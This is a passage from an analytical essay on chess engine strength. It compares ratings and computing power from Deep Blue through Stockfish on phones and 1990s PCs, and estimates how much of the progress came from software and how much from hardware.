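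The phone had between 1/5,000 and 1/10,000 of the computing power Moravec estimated for Deep Blue, a gap of 12 to 13 doublings. On the average slope of his chart, a machine of 320 to 660 MIPS should have had a rating of 1,600 to 1,700, the level of a club player. The phone played about a thousand points better than that. Even if the Mercosur Cup shows only that the phone was at least a 2,650 player, the gap is still more than 900 points, and better software is the only candidate explanation large enough to account for it.

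A contributor to the forum thread *Revolutionizing handheld chess* wrote that Stockfish, a good free program written for faster computers, had no chance against HIARCS on the early iPhones, where its search "falls apart tactically". On the iPhone 4, Stockfish improved by more than the increase in speed seemed to explain.

### How engines get a rating without human opponents

Chess programs, or engines, now play almost entirely against one another, and volunteers compute their ratings from those games. The oldest rating list is that of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), founded in 1984. According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*, the SSDF tests programs at the classical human pace of 40 moves in two hours, with a separate computer for each side. Chessprogramming Wiki's *SSDF* says the association initially did "a lot of calibrations" to match its ratings to human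 ones, so its early ratings could be compared with those of human players. Later ratings are linked to the human scale only through a chain of games in which each new engine played slightly older ones.

The other two main lists, CCRL and CEGT, are larger and use faster games. On 16 May 2026, CCRL's blitz list was based on 1,961,809 games by 2,782 programs, played at a pace equivalent to two minutes per side plus one second a move on an Intel i7-4770K, a desktop processor from 2013 (CCRL, 2026). Testers with other computers adjust the clock using a Stockfish benchmark, according to *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026). No humans play in these games, so they establish only the rating differences between engines, often to within ten points.

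The overall level of a rating list is arbitrary, as the group's own tables show. CCRL rates Stockfish 18 at 4,093 on its list for Fischer random chess, in which players shuffle the pieces behind the pawns before the game. The same engine is rated 3,829 on the list for Chess324, a milder shuffle that leaves the kings and rooks on their usual squares. One of the testers had recently restarted the Chess324 list from scratch. The 264-point gap comes from the lists' different zero points rather than from Stockfish playing better at Fischer random chess.

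Drift is a slower problem. Each time a new engine beats an older one by 50 points, the SSDF list rises by 50. If gains between engines exaggerate gains against people, as they probably did in Thompson's self-play experiments with Belle, the error accumulates. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) gives Lc0 0.29.0, a neural-network engine, a rating of 3,610 after 297 games, making it the list's first entry above 3,600. That is 861 points above the HIARCS phone of 2009. If 100 points among engines were worth 70 against humans, the list would have gained about 260 points too many over that range.

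Draws, by contrast, compress the ratings at the top. On CCRL's blitz list, engines rated near 2,500 draw about a quarter of their games, and those near 3,000 about a third. Stockfish 17.1, which leads the list with 3,792 on eight cores, draws 75%. Reckless 0.9.0, 26 points behind on a single core, draws 90%. In a forum exchange, *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* (2024), Banks explains that both CCRL and CEGT start their games from balanced openings, and that the best engines search so deeply that they rarely outplay each other.

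Ed Schröder, a veteran chess programmer, has posted figures that can be used to measure the compression. His *Diary STC rating list* reports a run of 27,000 games in January 2026 in which a development version of Stockfish won 8,937, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358. Its score of 64% is worth a lead of 100 rating points over its opponents. With draws left out, it won 87% of the games, which is worth 327 points. Against Reckless alone, leaving out draws raises its lead from 48 points to 167.

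In the thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, where Schröder posted a list of ratings that leave out draws, one contributor defends the method. He calls the result "WILO", for wins and losses, and argues that its gains don't shrink as the engines get more time. He says it can be approximated by starting games from openings near the line between a win and a draw, then doubling the rating difference. But WILO ratings aren't Elo ratings, and human ratings count draws. Engine ratings that count draws are therefore the right kind to compare with Kasparov's, even though they compress the differences between engines and hide how lopsided their games have become.

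Compression also suggests that ratings have a ceiling. If the best engine could draw half its games against a perfect player and lose the rest, it would score 25%, and perfect play would be only about 190 points above it. No future engine could then exceed its rating by more than that on the same list, however fast the computer. Ratings can't keep rising in a straight line with computing power in a game that ends in a draw when both sides play well enough.

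### Stockfish on a current phone

The current release, Stockfish 19, dates from 5 September 2026, according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026). The project measured Stockfish 19 at up to 44 points above version 18, and version 18 at up to 46 points above version 17. When it announced Stockfish 18, the project said the program is stronger than any human "even when running on older or low-end hardware".

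For chess, a phone from late 2025 is not low-end hardware. Android Authority measured single-core Geekbench scores of 3,843 for the iPhone 17 Pro and 3,641 for a phone with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5. 3DTested, a less established site, gives scores of about 3,400 and 3,500 for two of the fastest desktop processors. A phone can't sustain this speed for long because it heats up, but blitz games are short.

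Stockfish's speed on a phone can be estimated from its speed on servers. The project reports over 500 million positions per second on the highest-end hardware, which is 8 million MIPS at Moravec's rate, so general-purpose machines have now passed Deep Blue in raw positions per second as well. A server of that class has several hundred cores, so each must search one to two million positions per second. A phone core with a desktop-class score should search about as many, which is equivalent to 16,000 to 32,000 MIPS. Qualcomm's *Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5* gives a clock speed of 4.74 GHz, so the core would have to complete between three and seven instructions per cycle. The upper figure is probably too high, but the order of magnitude is right.

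CEGT (2020) rated a development version of Stockfish at 3,526 on one core in June 2020, several major releases ago. CCRL's lists allow an indirect estimate for the current version. Stockfish 18 and Reckless 0.9.0 are within eight points of each other on both of the shuffled lists, and Reckless is rated 3,766 on one core on the blitz list. Stockfish 18 should therefore be close to 3,770 there, and version 19 a little higher. CCRL began testing Stockfish 19 on one core in the week of its release.

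The reference processor for that figure is the 2013 desktop chip, which is slower than a current phone core, so the phone should reach at least this rating. Using one core instead of eight lowers the rating surprisingly little at this level. Even in 2020, when the engines drew less often, CEGT rated Komodo 14.0 at 3,472 with four cores and 3,425 with two.

### Odds games as a link to human ratings

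If the scale reached that far, a rating of 3,770 would put a phone more than 900 points above Kasparov, who would expect to score about one point in 270 games. A handicap makes the comparison measurable again by bringing the score back towards 50%, where the Elo formula works best.

In announcing Stockfish 11 in January 2020, the Stockfish project estimated that the program, running on a modern four-core processor, could give the human champion time odds of 1,000 to 1 at classical pace and still be "on par with him". If the champion takes three minutes over a move, the program takes about a fifth of a second. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings. The champion, Magnus Carlsen, was rated about 2,870, so at 30 to 50 points per doubling the program with full time would be worth 3,170 to 3,370 on the human scale. That summer CEGT rated Stockfish 11 at 3,448 on its list for the slowest games.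 The two figures agree if a doubling is worth 58 points, which is possible, since extra time helps most when there is very little of it. If a doubling is worth only 30 to 50 points, the CEGT rating was 80 to 280 points too high.

This is an estimate by the program's developers, not a match result. It implies that on a phone, with one core of similar speed instead of four, Stockfish 11 would still have had about 250 times the computing power it needed to play at champion level.

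Engines can also be handicapped by giving up material, an older practice than time odds. Since 2024, versions of the engine Leela trained for odds play have played grandmasters on the website Lichess after starting without a knight, a rook or even a queen. These are competitive games between people and engines, which the engine rating lists don't include, but they are harder to convert into ratings. If an engine breaks even with a grandmaster rated 2,600 at knight odds, its rating is 2,600 plus the value of a knight in rating points, and that value depends on who is playing. A grandmaster usually wins with an extra knight, while a beginner often fails to notice it. Masters almost never play each other at knight odds, so there is little data for estimating the knight's value at their level. Most of the online games are also fast, which favours the engine. For now, these games confirm that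 the gap between engines and people is very large, but the time-odds estimate gives a better idea of its size.

### The later machines on both axes

The table compares the later machines with Deep Blue. Where a machine has two MIPS figures, one comes from the processor's benchmark and the other from the count of positions, as described above. The last column gives the rating expected from the average slope of Moravec's chart, starting from 800 points at 0.3 MIPS and adding 82 for each doubling of computing power. Deep Junior is missing because its 3–3 draw with Kasparov establishes its strength but not its computing power. The Stockfish rating comes from games against other engines and may be a few hundred points too high for the human scale.

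| Machine | Processor | Positions per second | MIPS | Rating | Rating on Moravec's slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 480 chess chips | 200 million | 3.2 million | 2,700–2,850 | 2,715 |
| Deep Fritz, 2002 | 8 Pentium IIIs, 900 MHz | 3–3.5 million | 14,000–56,000 | about 2,800, from a 4–4 draw with Kramnik | 2,070–2,240 |
| X3D Fritz, 2003 | 4 Xeons, 2.8 GHz | – | up to 21,000 | about 2,830, from a 2–2 draw with Kasparov | up to 2,120 |
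| Deep Fritz, 2006 | PC server | 9.5 million | 43,000–151,000 | about 2,870, from a 4–2 win over Kramnik | 2,200–2,350 |
| Pocket Fritz 4, 2009 | ARM11 phone, 528 MHz | 20,000 | 320–660 | 2,700–2,800 | 1,620–1,710 |
| Stockfish 18 or 19, 2026 | one core of a current phone | 1–2 million (estimated) | 16,000–32,000 | about 3,770 on CCRL's blitz list (inferred) | 2,090–2,170 |

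## How much of the gain came from software

The later machines play between 500 and 1,700 points above the average slope of Moravec's chart, mostly because of better software. Software's share of overall chess progress is harder to establish, because programs and computers improved together for sixty years. Published estimates of the share due to computing power range from 30% to 88%.

The direct way to separate the effects of software and hardware is to run different programs on the same computer, so that any difference in rating comes from the software. Running the same program on different computers measures the effect of the hardware. The experimenter doesn't need the old computer for this, because a fast machine given little time can examine as many positions as a slow machine given more.

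### Why the shares depend on the order

The website Computer Chess Index (2026) rates the major Stockfish releases since 2016 on a single PC at several time limits. A game with 60 seconds per side gives a program 7.5 times as much computing time as a game with 8 seconds, which is like running it on a computer 7.5 times as fast. Four of the ratings, for an older and a newer release at both time limits, therefore make a complete swap test.

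| | 8 seconds per side | 60 seconds per side | Gain from time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 (2016) | 3,032 | 3,279 | 247 |
| Stockfish 18 (2026) | 3,553 | 3,627 | 74 |
| Gain from software | 521 | 348 | |

The rating rises by 595 points from the old program with 8 seconds to the new one with 60. The extra time accounts for 247 of those points (42%) if we add it before changing the program, but only 74 (12%) if we add it afterward. Neither order is more correct. We assume that the lists for short and long games share a zero point, but a shift between them would not change the 173-point difference between the two estimates.

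The software gains are easier to interpret because each comes from a single rating list. Stockfish gained 348 to 521 points on fixed hardware in a little over nine years, or 38 to 56 points a year.

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished three causes of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He offered up to $10,000 for an experiment to measure the third, where the software and hardware gains overlap. He proposed two matches. The first runs an old program on the hardware of its day and measures how little computing power a modern program needs to beat it. The second runs the modern program on modern hardware and measures how much computing power the old program needs to keep up. If the factor by which the old program needs more computing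 power is much larger than the factor by which the modern program can manage with less, programmers have mostly learned to use speed that their predecessors didn't have.

### Stockfish 8 on a PC from 1994

Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, had already run half of this experiment in August 2020. He estimated that Stockfish 8 would play at Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2,850, on a PC with a 100 MHz Intel 486 processor, which went on sale in 1994. He had Stockfish play some 10,000 games against slower copies of itself and several older engines, imitating slow hardware by limiting how many positions it could search. He then used published benchmarks to convert search speeds into MIPS. Stockfish's rating fell to 2,850 at 68 MIPS, and he put the 486's speed at 70 MIPS.

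That rating is plausible on Moravec's scale. A 200 MHz Pentium is worth about 220 MIPS by Burd's benchmark, so a 75 MHz Pentium would be worth about 83, and the fastest 486 was a little slower than that. The gap to Moravec's figure for Deep Blue is then

3,200,000 / 70 ≈ 46,000

log₂ 46,000 ≈ 15.5 doublings

A 70 MIPS machine should have a rating of about 1,450, based on the average slope of Moravec's chart. Stockfish 8 would have exceeded that by 1,400 points.

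A year later, Hippke (2021) repeated the work in a form others could check, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. He started from CCRL's rating of 3,302 for Stockfish 8 on a 2.4 GHz Athlon, at 40 moves in 15 minutes. Stockfish searched 777,000 positions per second on that processor, or 17.5 million in the 22.5 seconds available for an average move. He then matched Stockfish against a copy with half as much time, matched that copy against another with half the first copy's time, and so on, adding up the rating differences.

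| Positions per move | Rating | Points lost in the last halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | – |
| 8.7 million | 3,288 | 14 |
| 4.4 million | 3,268 | 20 |
| 2.2 million | 3,240 | 28 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 35 |
| 546,000 | 3,097 | 108 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 67 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 175 |
| 34,000 | 2,716 | 86 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 | 277 |
| 8,500 | 2,238 | 201 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 335 |

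To match these numbers to years, Hippke used speeds measured by running Stockfish 8 on real PCs. It searched 1,000 positions per second on a 33 MHz 386 from 1989, 6,200 on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, and 127,000 on a 500 MHz Pentium III from 1999. He now estimated that home PCs could have reached Kasparov's level in 1997 instead of 1994, and considered this more realistic because it no longer depended on MIPS. Commercial programs of the time did not reach that level on the PCs of their day until about 2006, so the newer software was equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress.

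### How far to trust the estimate

Hippke's table and benchmarks point to a date before 1997. By interpolation, Stockfish 8 reaches a rating of 2,850 at about 83,000 positions per move. At Hippke's time per move, that is 3,700 positions per second, and the 1995 Pentium was faster than that. At the three minutes per move that Deep Blue and Kasparov had, even the 386 would have been fast enough. It is hard to believe that a 386 could beat a grandmaster, and there are two reasons to think the table overstates how well Stockfish plays on slow computers.

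The losses in the top rows are suspiciously small. The first three halvings lowered the rating by only 62 points in total. According to *Useful data*, a collection of test results by Stockfish's developers, a version given eight times as long, 480 seconds a game instead of 60, gained 218 points. Hippke played only 100 games for the first comparison. Even if 80% of them were draws, the 95% margin of error would be about 30 points either way, so his loss of 14 points is weak evidence by itself. If each of the first four halvings lowered the rating by 73 points, the average gain per doubling in the developers' test, every rating further down would drop by about 195 points. Stockfish would then need about 320,000 positions per move to reach 2,850.

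The other reason is that CCRL's ratings may be too high for the human scale. If they are 200 points too high, Stockfish needs a list rating of 3,050 to match Kasparov. With both corrections, the requirement rises to 1.6 million positions per move. At three minutes a move, that is 8,900 positions per second, which is slightly more than the 1995 Pentium could search and equal to about 120 MIPS. The gap to Deep Blue shrinks only from 15.5 doublings to 14.7, because the longer thinking time of a real match allows time for most of the extra positions.

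The matches between copies of Stockfish introduce an error in the opposite direction. If self-play exaggerates the value of speed, as it probably did with Belle, the slow copies are stronger than the table suggests.

A separate test counts positions searched instead of MIPS. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* reports more than 110,000 games played at fixed numbers of positions per move. Stockfish needed fewer than 100,000 positions per move to beat Fruit, an older engine about as strong as a top human player, and fewer than 1,000 to beat a good club player. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions per second, or about 36 billion in three minutes, which is 360,000 times as many as Stockfish needed to beat Fruit. The paper mistakenly gives the 200 million figure as positions per move.

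Commenters on Hippke's first experiment raised the question of memory, because he had let Stockfish use 1 GB, far more than a 1994 PC would have had. Most of it holds the table of positions already searched, and a slow computer has fewer positions to store. The Stockfish developers found that shrinking this table from 64 MB to 1 MB lowered version 15.1's rating by about 48 points in one-minute games, while shrinking it to 16 MB had no measurable effect. Memory speed may matter more. Hippke compared benchmarks and found that an old Pentium searched only about 20 positions per second for each MIPS, against 47 for a modern processor, which would take roughly one doubling off the gap. In the other direction, nobody has tuned Stockfish for a 486, and Hippke thought an unmodified program might run a few times slower as a result.

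One commenter argued that even if the numbers are right, Stockfish shows that chess programmers in 1997 could have used their computers much better, but not that programmers today could do the same. Chess may be close to solved as a programming problem.

The gap therefore seems to be about 15 doublings, give or take two or three. The 2009 phone had 12 to 13 doublings less computing power than Deep Blue, so the tournament result and the simulation agree fairly well.

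### Old programs on new computers

Hippke (2021) ran the other half of Christiano's test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. He needed a 1990s program that modern testing software could control. Fritz was the obvious choice but had no suitable interface before 2001, so he used Rebel 6.0, from a series of programs that had been among the strongest since 1980. Rebel played Stockfish 14 overnight on a modern computer and lost all 1,000 games.

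This result gives only a lower limit for the gap. With no draws in 1,000 games, the true chance of a draw is probably below 0.3%, which corresponds to a lead of at least 1,130 points. At 70 points per doubling of speed, Rebel would have needed a computer 65,000 times as fast, or faster still if later doublings added fewer points. An awkward interface may have handicapped Rebel a little.

Rebel was rated 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, the hardware of its day, which allows a rough estimate of the software gain on old computers. At three minutes a move, Stockfish 8 would search about 1.3 million positions on the same processor, but by Hippke's table it needs only about 17,000 to reach Rebel's level, or 26,000 if the top of the table is too flat. Newer software was therefore equivalent to 50 to 80 times more computing power on old hardware, and at least tens of thousands of times more on new hardware.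 Adaptation to bigger computers, Christiano's third cause, seems to be the largest of the software gains.

Hippke got a measurable result by comparing two versions of Stockfish. Version 3 dates from 2013 and version 13 from 2021, and a good desktop processor became about eight times as fast between those years. He found that:

- Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing power to play as well as Stockfish 13.
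- With eight times as much, it gained 189 points.

He compared the 189 points with the gap between the two versions, which was 379 points on CCRL's list and 631 in Stockfish's own tests against itself. From this he concluded that hardware explained 30–50% of progress and software 50–70%. But both gaps come from games on equal hardware, so they measure the software gain alone. The total gain also includes the faster computer:

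189 / (189 + 379) ≈ 33%

From 2013 to 2021, hardware gave Stockfish 8 times the computing power, or three doublings, and software improvements were equivalent to a further factor of 32, or five doublings. Hardware therefore accounted for three of the eight doublings, or 38% of Stockfish's improvement, at least in the fast games Hippke tested.

In the discussion under Christiano's post, he had earlier guessed that 70% of the gain came from software and 30% from hardware. He assumed that computing power grew 400-fold over eight years and that each doubling added 70 points, and he calculated a gain of 375 points from this. But 400-fold growth at that rate gives 605 points. A gain of 375 points would require about 40-fold growth, and his later comparison found 8-fold growth.

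### Two studies of the historical record

Katja Grace, then a visiting researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected chess ratings for *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) from several engine lists and from older estimates, including the chart in Moravec's book. Chess programs had gained about 50 points a year for four decades. Grace had no swap experiments to draw on, but she concluded that hardware was responsible for roughly half of this gain and called the estimates "very noisy".

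Her best evidence on hardware came from 2008, when the Swedish rating list moved to new computers. The new processors were twice as fast, had four times as many cores and ran a 64-bit operating system. Programs gained 120 points on average. Other tests suggested that each doubling of processors added 30 to 60 points and the change to 64 bits added about 30. That left between 0 and 30 points for the doubling of speed, whereas forum users generally estimated 60.

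In the same year, the Swedish list changed computers just after adding Rybka 3, so the jump in its top rating mixed the effects of hardware and software. Rybka 3, a new version, produced similar jumps on lists whose hardware hadn't changed. To show that software mattered, Grace compared versions of Rybka on equal hardware and found that version 4.1 led version 1.1 by about 200 points. She also rejected an older claim that each extra ply had added 200 points between 1978 and 1989, because it would mean software had contributed almost nothing in those eleven years.

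Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gave computing power a much larger share. (Neil Thompson, an economist at MIT, should not be confused with Ken Thompson, who built Belle.) They gathered data on programs from 1957 to 2019, using games against people until 2006 and the World Computer Chess Championship after that. Over the period, computing power, which they measured in positions per second, grew a hundred-million-fold. A straight line through 31 programs gives

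rating = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second)

which is 73 points per doubling. Computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings and everything else the remaining 12%.

The 88% measures how closely the ratings follow the line. It would be hardware's share of progress only if software had improved independently of hardware, but both improved year after year. If software had added 20 points a year regardless of computing power, the regression would still have attributed most of those points to computing power, because computers got faster over the same years. Thompson and colleagues partly concede this when they say that their figure for computing power implicitly includes "the algorithm changes needed to harness it", which means it counts Christiano's third cause as part of his second.

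The machines that break the usual pattern are more informative. At 200 million positions per second, the line predicts a rating of about 3,090 for Deep Blue, which is at least 240 points too high. For the 2009 phone, at 20,000 positions per second, it predicts about 2,120, which is about 600 points too low. Both errors exceed the fit's typical error of 180 points. Between Deep Blue and the Deep Fritz that beat Kramnik in 2006, search speed fell by a factor of 21. The line predicts a 320-point drop in rating from that change, but the later program was at least as strong. The economists' cost data show that spending on chess hardware peaked with Deep Blue and then fell, and they acknowledge that their causal argument is weaker for chess after 1997.

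The 88% describes a period when designers added computing power and learned to use it at the same time. Grace's estimate of half and the Stockfish comparison's estimate of a third are closer to the effect of hardware alone, and they also cover different years, so no single percentage could be right for all three.

### What a doubling is worth now

Modern engines still gain from speed, but the size of the gain depends mainly on how much thinking time they already have. The table lists several measurements. The older Stockfish figures are averages across an eightfold increase in thinking time, and the figure for short games combines two tests.

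| Program | Thinking time | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Komodo | 0.5 to 1 second per move | 107 |
| Komodo | 2 to 4 seconds per move | 81 |
| Stockfish, older version | 10 to 80 seconds per game | 131 |
| Stockfish, older version | 60 to 480 seconds per game | 73 |
| Stockfish, 2023 development version | 60 seconds per game | 76 |
| Stockfish 8, Hippke's first three halvings | about 3 to 22 seconds per move on an old PC | 21 |

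The Komodo figures come from the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, where a weaker engine, Gaviota, still gained about 125 points per doubling. In another thread, *Stockfish 8*, Kai Laskos estimated a gain of about 90 points per doubling in games of a few minutes. More recently, Pope (2025) estimated 50 to 80 points, "probably on the low end", in *Multi-Threading at Root*. Hippke's figure of 21 points is well below all of these. Most of these values are higher than the 30 points Regan suggested in 2014, and several are close to the 82 points of Moravec's chart. But like Belle's results, they come from self-play and probably overstate the gain against people.

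One reason for the shrinking gains is that better engines draw more. In 2016, according to Chess Programming Wiki, Andreas Strangmüller repeatedly doubled the thinking time of Komodo 9.3, with 3,000 games for each doubling. Laskos extended the results in *Doubling of time control* and predicted that at 3,700 to 3,800 on CCRL's scale, a further doubling would gain nothing and every game would be drawn. He later withdrew some of his more general claims about such curves, but this prediction has held up quite well. The best engines on CCRL's blitz list are now in that range and draw most of their games.

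Gains may also shrink because developers tune their programs for certain speeds. Christiano asked whether this or chess itself was the cause, and Hippke replied that Stockfish's developers do most of their testing in games of about 30 seconds, with a few million positions per move, and that nobody optimises for much slower computers. The details of the curve also depend on the program. The gain per doubling for Houdini 3, an older engine than Stockfish 8, fell from 303 points at a few thousand positions per move to 79 at about four million, without the sudden flattening in Hippke's table for Stockfish 8.

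Software gains can be measured by how much extra time an older program needs to score equally with a newer one. Draws don't compress this measure, called time odds, as they do rating differences. The Stockfish developers found that version 14 needed about 6 times as long to match version 17 in games of 10 seconds, and about 16 times as long in games of 60 seconds. The second figure is an extrapolation, because they tested the longer games only up to a factor of 8. The two versions came out about three years apart, so software gains over that period were equivalent to between 2.6 and 4 doublings of computing time.

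Rating points and time odds can give opposite impressions of the same progress. On balanced openings, version 17's lead over version 14 shrank from 108 points in the short games to 72 in the long ones, but its advantage in time odds more than doubled. The newer program makes better use of a long search, but more of the long games end in draws.

### What the programmers changed

Most of the savings in search come from not looking at moves that are unlikely to matter. Alpha-beta search skips only those lines that provably can't change the result. Modern programs take calculated risks beyond that, mainly in three ways:

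- **Null-move pruning** lets the opponent move twice in a row. If the position is still too good for the opponent to have allowed it, the program drops the line after a shallow search.
- **Late-move reductions** rely on good move ordering. The program searches the first few moves to full depth and the rest less deeply, and it repeats a reduced search at full depth only if the move looks surprisingly good.
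- **Futility pruning** works near the end of a line. When one side is far behind, the program skips quiet moves that can't make up the difference.

Better software has slowed the growth of the search with depth. To reach a nominal depth of 49 plies from the starting position, Stockfish 10 searched 121 billion positions and Stockfish 17 searched 357 million, 338 times fewer. On average, each extra ply multiplied the number of positions searched by 1.68 in Stockfish 10 and by 1.49 in Stockfish 17. For plain alpha-beta with good move ordering, the multiplier is about 6.

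That factor of 338 overstates the gain in strength, because a nominal depth of 49 doesn't mean the same thing in both programs. The newer one skips more moves as it searches and sometimes misses something. On Computer Chess Index's list for one-minute games, version 17 leads version 10 by 295 points, which is about four doublings at 73 points each, whereas a factor of 338 would be more than eight. Those four doublings also include the effect of a completely new evaluation function.

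The new evaluation function is NNUE, a small neural network that Stockfish adopted in version 12 in 2020. A conventional network recomputes everything for each position, which is far too slow for a search that examines a million positions per second. Because most moves change only one or two pieces, NNUE keeps the results of its first layer and updates only the parts those pieces affect. When the developers switched off this shortcut in a 2023 version, Stockfish's speed fell from 1.29 million to 0.70 million positions per second, and it lost 68 points.

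Even with the shortcut, the network slows the search. The last version with a handwritten evaluation function searched 2.3 million positions per second on the same model of processor. The network's better judgement still far more than made up for the lost speed. In the developers' tests, version 12 gained 174 to 217 points over version 11, depending on the openings. On Computer Chess Index, the gain was 168 points in the shortest games and 90 in the longest. Programmers in Deep Blue's time had to leave out knowledge to keep a PC program fast, and NNUE let programs use far more of it without slowing them too much.

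NNUE is also adapted to newer hardware. It runs fast because modern processors can perform the same arithmetic on many small numbers at once, which a 486 could not do. Hippke found that Leela, which uses much larger networks, gained slightly more than conventional programs from extra computing power and lost more when it had less. NNUE doesn't affect his estimate for the 1994 PC, which used Stockfish 8, released four years before Stockfish adopted NNUE.

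Hippke guessed that large endgame tables, which store the correct result for every position with few pieces, were worth about 50 rating points. Stockfish's developers measured a smaller gain from tables covering up to six pieces, about 16 points for Stockfish 8 and less than 3 for Stockfish 15.

Programmers also began to share their work. Robert Houdart, who wrote the engine Houdini, said that two decades earlier he would have had to invent every part of an engine himself, and he credited two open-source programs, Stockfish and IPPOLIT, with much of Houdini's strength. Grace looked at ratings up to 2013 for a general speed-up in progress from open source and found none.

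### Computing power spent on development

Stockfish's developers test changes to the program on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers. The new version plays the old one, usually in very fast games, and the developers keep the change only if the results show an improvement. In fast games, a change that makes the program 0.25% faster has an even chance of passing.

The strongest argument for computing power is that a chart of computing speed during play leaves out the computers that helped develop the program. Hippke ran 2016 software on the equivalent of a 1994 PC, but nobody could have written that software on 1994 PCs. Christiano saw this problem and asked entrants to exclude opening books, endgame tables and learned rules that would have taken more computing power than the old programmers had, or at least to measure their influence.

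A tester needs about 190,000 games to distinguish a one-point Elo improvement from zero at two standard errors, if 60% of games are draws. The result of a single game then has a standard deviation of about 0.32 points, while one Elo point changes the expected score by 0.0014. At half a minute per game, the test takes 66 days on one modern processor core. A 75 MHz Pentium would need about 38 years to search the same number of positions. Stockfish has gained hundreds of points, largely through small steps, and failed ideas need testing too.

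In the developers' published data, the comparison of versions 14 and 17 with time odds took 16 matches of 71,680 games each, more than 1.1 million games in all. The basic time on both clocks alone adds up to about seven years of processor time for a single graph. At 1.29 million positions per second, the two versions would have searched about 300 trillion positions in that time, roughly 50 times as many as Deep Blue searched during its six games in 1997.

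Neural networks also need computing power for training before they play. NNUE learns from very large sets of positions that engines have already scored by searching, and Leela learned from games against itself. Once trained, an NNUE network evaluates a position in about a microsecond, and Leela's takes somewhat longer. One commenter on Christiano's post, using Go as the example, argued that most recent progress came from this training and that the underlying search methods are fairly old. A complete account would count the training as hardware, which would make software's share of the gain since 2020 much smaller.

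The argument is weaker for the larger ideas in Stockfish 8. The number of games needed to detect an improvement falls with the square of its size, so a 20-point gain shows up in about 480 games, which one 1990s PC could have played in a few weeks at a fast pace. Individual programmers with ordinary computers developed null-move pruning and the first forms of late-move reductions. Large-scale testing mattered more for the hundreds of small adjustments that followed. If those adjustments were worth 300 of Stockfish 8's points, then at 73 points per doubling of computing power, Stockfish 8 would need about four more doublings to match Kasparov without them. It would still need only about 1/3,000 of the computing power Moravec assigned to Deep Blue.

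## Whether chess supports Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power

Deep Blue's result is consistent with Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS for the brain, but it is equally consistent with a figure ten times lower or a thousand times higher. Estimating the brain's computing power from the match depends on how efficiently Kasparov's brain plays chess, which nobody has measured.

Written out in full, the argument is:

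1. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov.
2. Deep Blue had about 3% of the computing power that Moravec estimated for the brain.
3. Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 3%.
4. Therefore the match supports the estimate.

The match and the builders' papers give reasonable evidence for what the argument assumes about Deep Blue, but there is no comparable evidence for how efficiently Kasparov's brain applied its computing power to chess. Moravec judged an efficiency of 3% plausible only after the match, and he didn't say which efficiencies he would have found implausible. This makes the efficiency a free parameter. If a machine with computing power C plays as well as Kasparov, any estimate B of the brain's computing power can be made to fit that result by assuming an efficiency of C/B.

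### How widely efficiency can vary

Moravec's own paper shows how much the brain's efficiency depends on the task. He puts a person's general-purpose calculating ability at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second. That is less than one part in 100 trillion of the 100 million MIPS he estimates for the brain. At detecting edges, the retina is 100% efficient by definition, because Moravec used it to set the scale. He pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion and social interaction on the peaks. That places chess somewhere between the two extremes, which differ by a factor of more than 100 trillion.

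A beginner rated 600 and a champion rated 2,800 have brains of about the same size. Moravec's chart has a slope of 82 points per doubling of computing power, so the 2,200 points between them equal about 27 doublings. By his reasoning, the champion's brain therefore plays chess more than 100 million times as efficiently as the beginner's, a difference that must come from talent and training. With such a wide spread among people, it is hard to see why the best player's efficiency should be 3% and not 30% or 0.03%.

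### The percentage under other estimates

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold between the 1970s and the 1990s. His 1976 essay reached the lowest figure through two separate comparisons with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, which ran at just under 1 MIPS.

- **Vision.** He assumed that the visual system applies about 1,000 simple operations in succession to each million-point image, and handles ten images a second. That makes 10,000 such operations per second, and the PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one. It was therefore 1.6 million times too slow. He cut this to 100,000, because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of the picture.
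- **Neurons.** He assumed 40 billion neurons, each of which can fire or not fire once every millisecond. This gives 40 trillion bits per second, which he put at about a million times the PDP-10's maximum.

Moravec had an anatomical reason for later switching from neuron count to volume, and nothing suggests that he did it to fit the chess result. But the switch cut the efficiency Kasparov needed by a factor of ten.

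The table divides the computing power of three champion-level programs by four estimates of the brain's computing power. The highest estimate, Sandberg's, is based on signals between columns of cells in the cortex. For Stockfish 8 on a slow PC, the table uses the more cautious requirement of 120 MIPS.

| Program | 1 million MIPS (Moravec, 1970s) | 10 million MIPS (Moravec, 1980s) | 100 million MIPS (Moravec, 1997) | 10 billion MIPS (Sandberg) |
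|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, Hsu's conversion | 800% | 80% | 8% | 0.08% |
| Deep Blue, Moravec's conversion | 320% | 32% | 3% | 0.03% |
| Deep Fritz, 2006, at Moravec's rate | 15% | 1.5% | 0.15% | 0.0015% |
| Stockfish 8 at 120 MIPS | 1 in 8,300 | 1 in 83,000 | 1 in 830,000 | 1 in 83 million |

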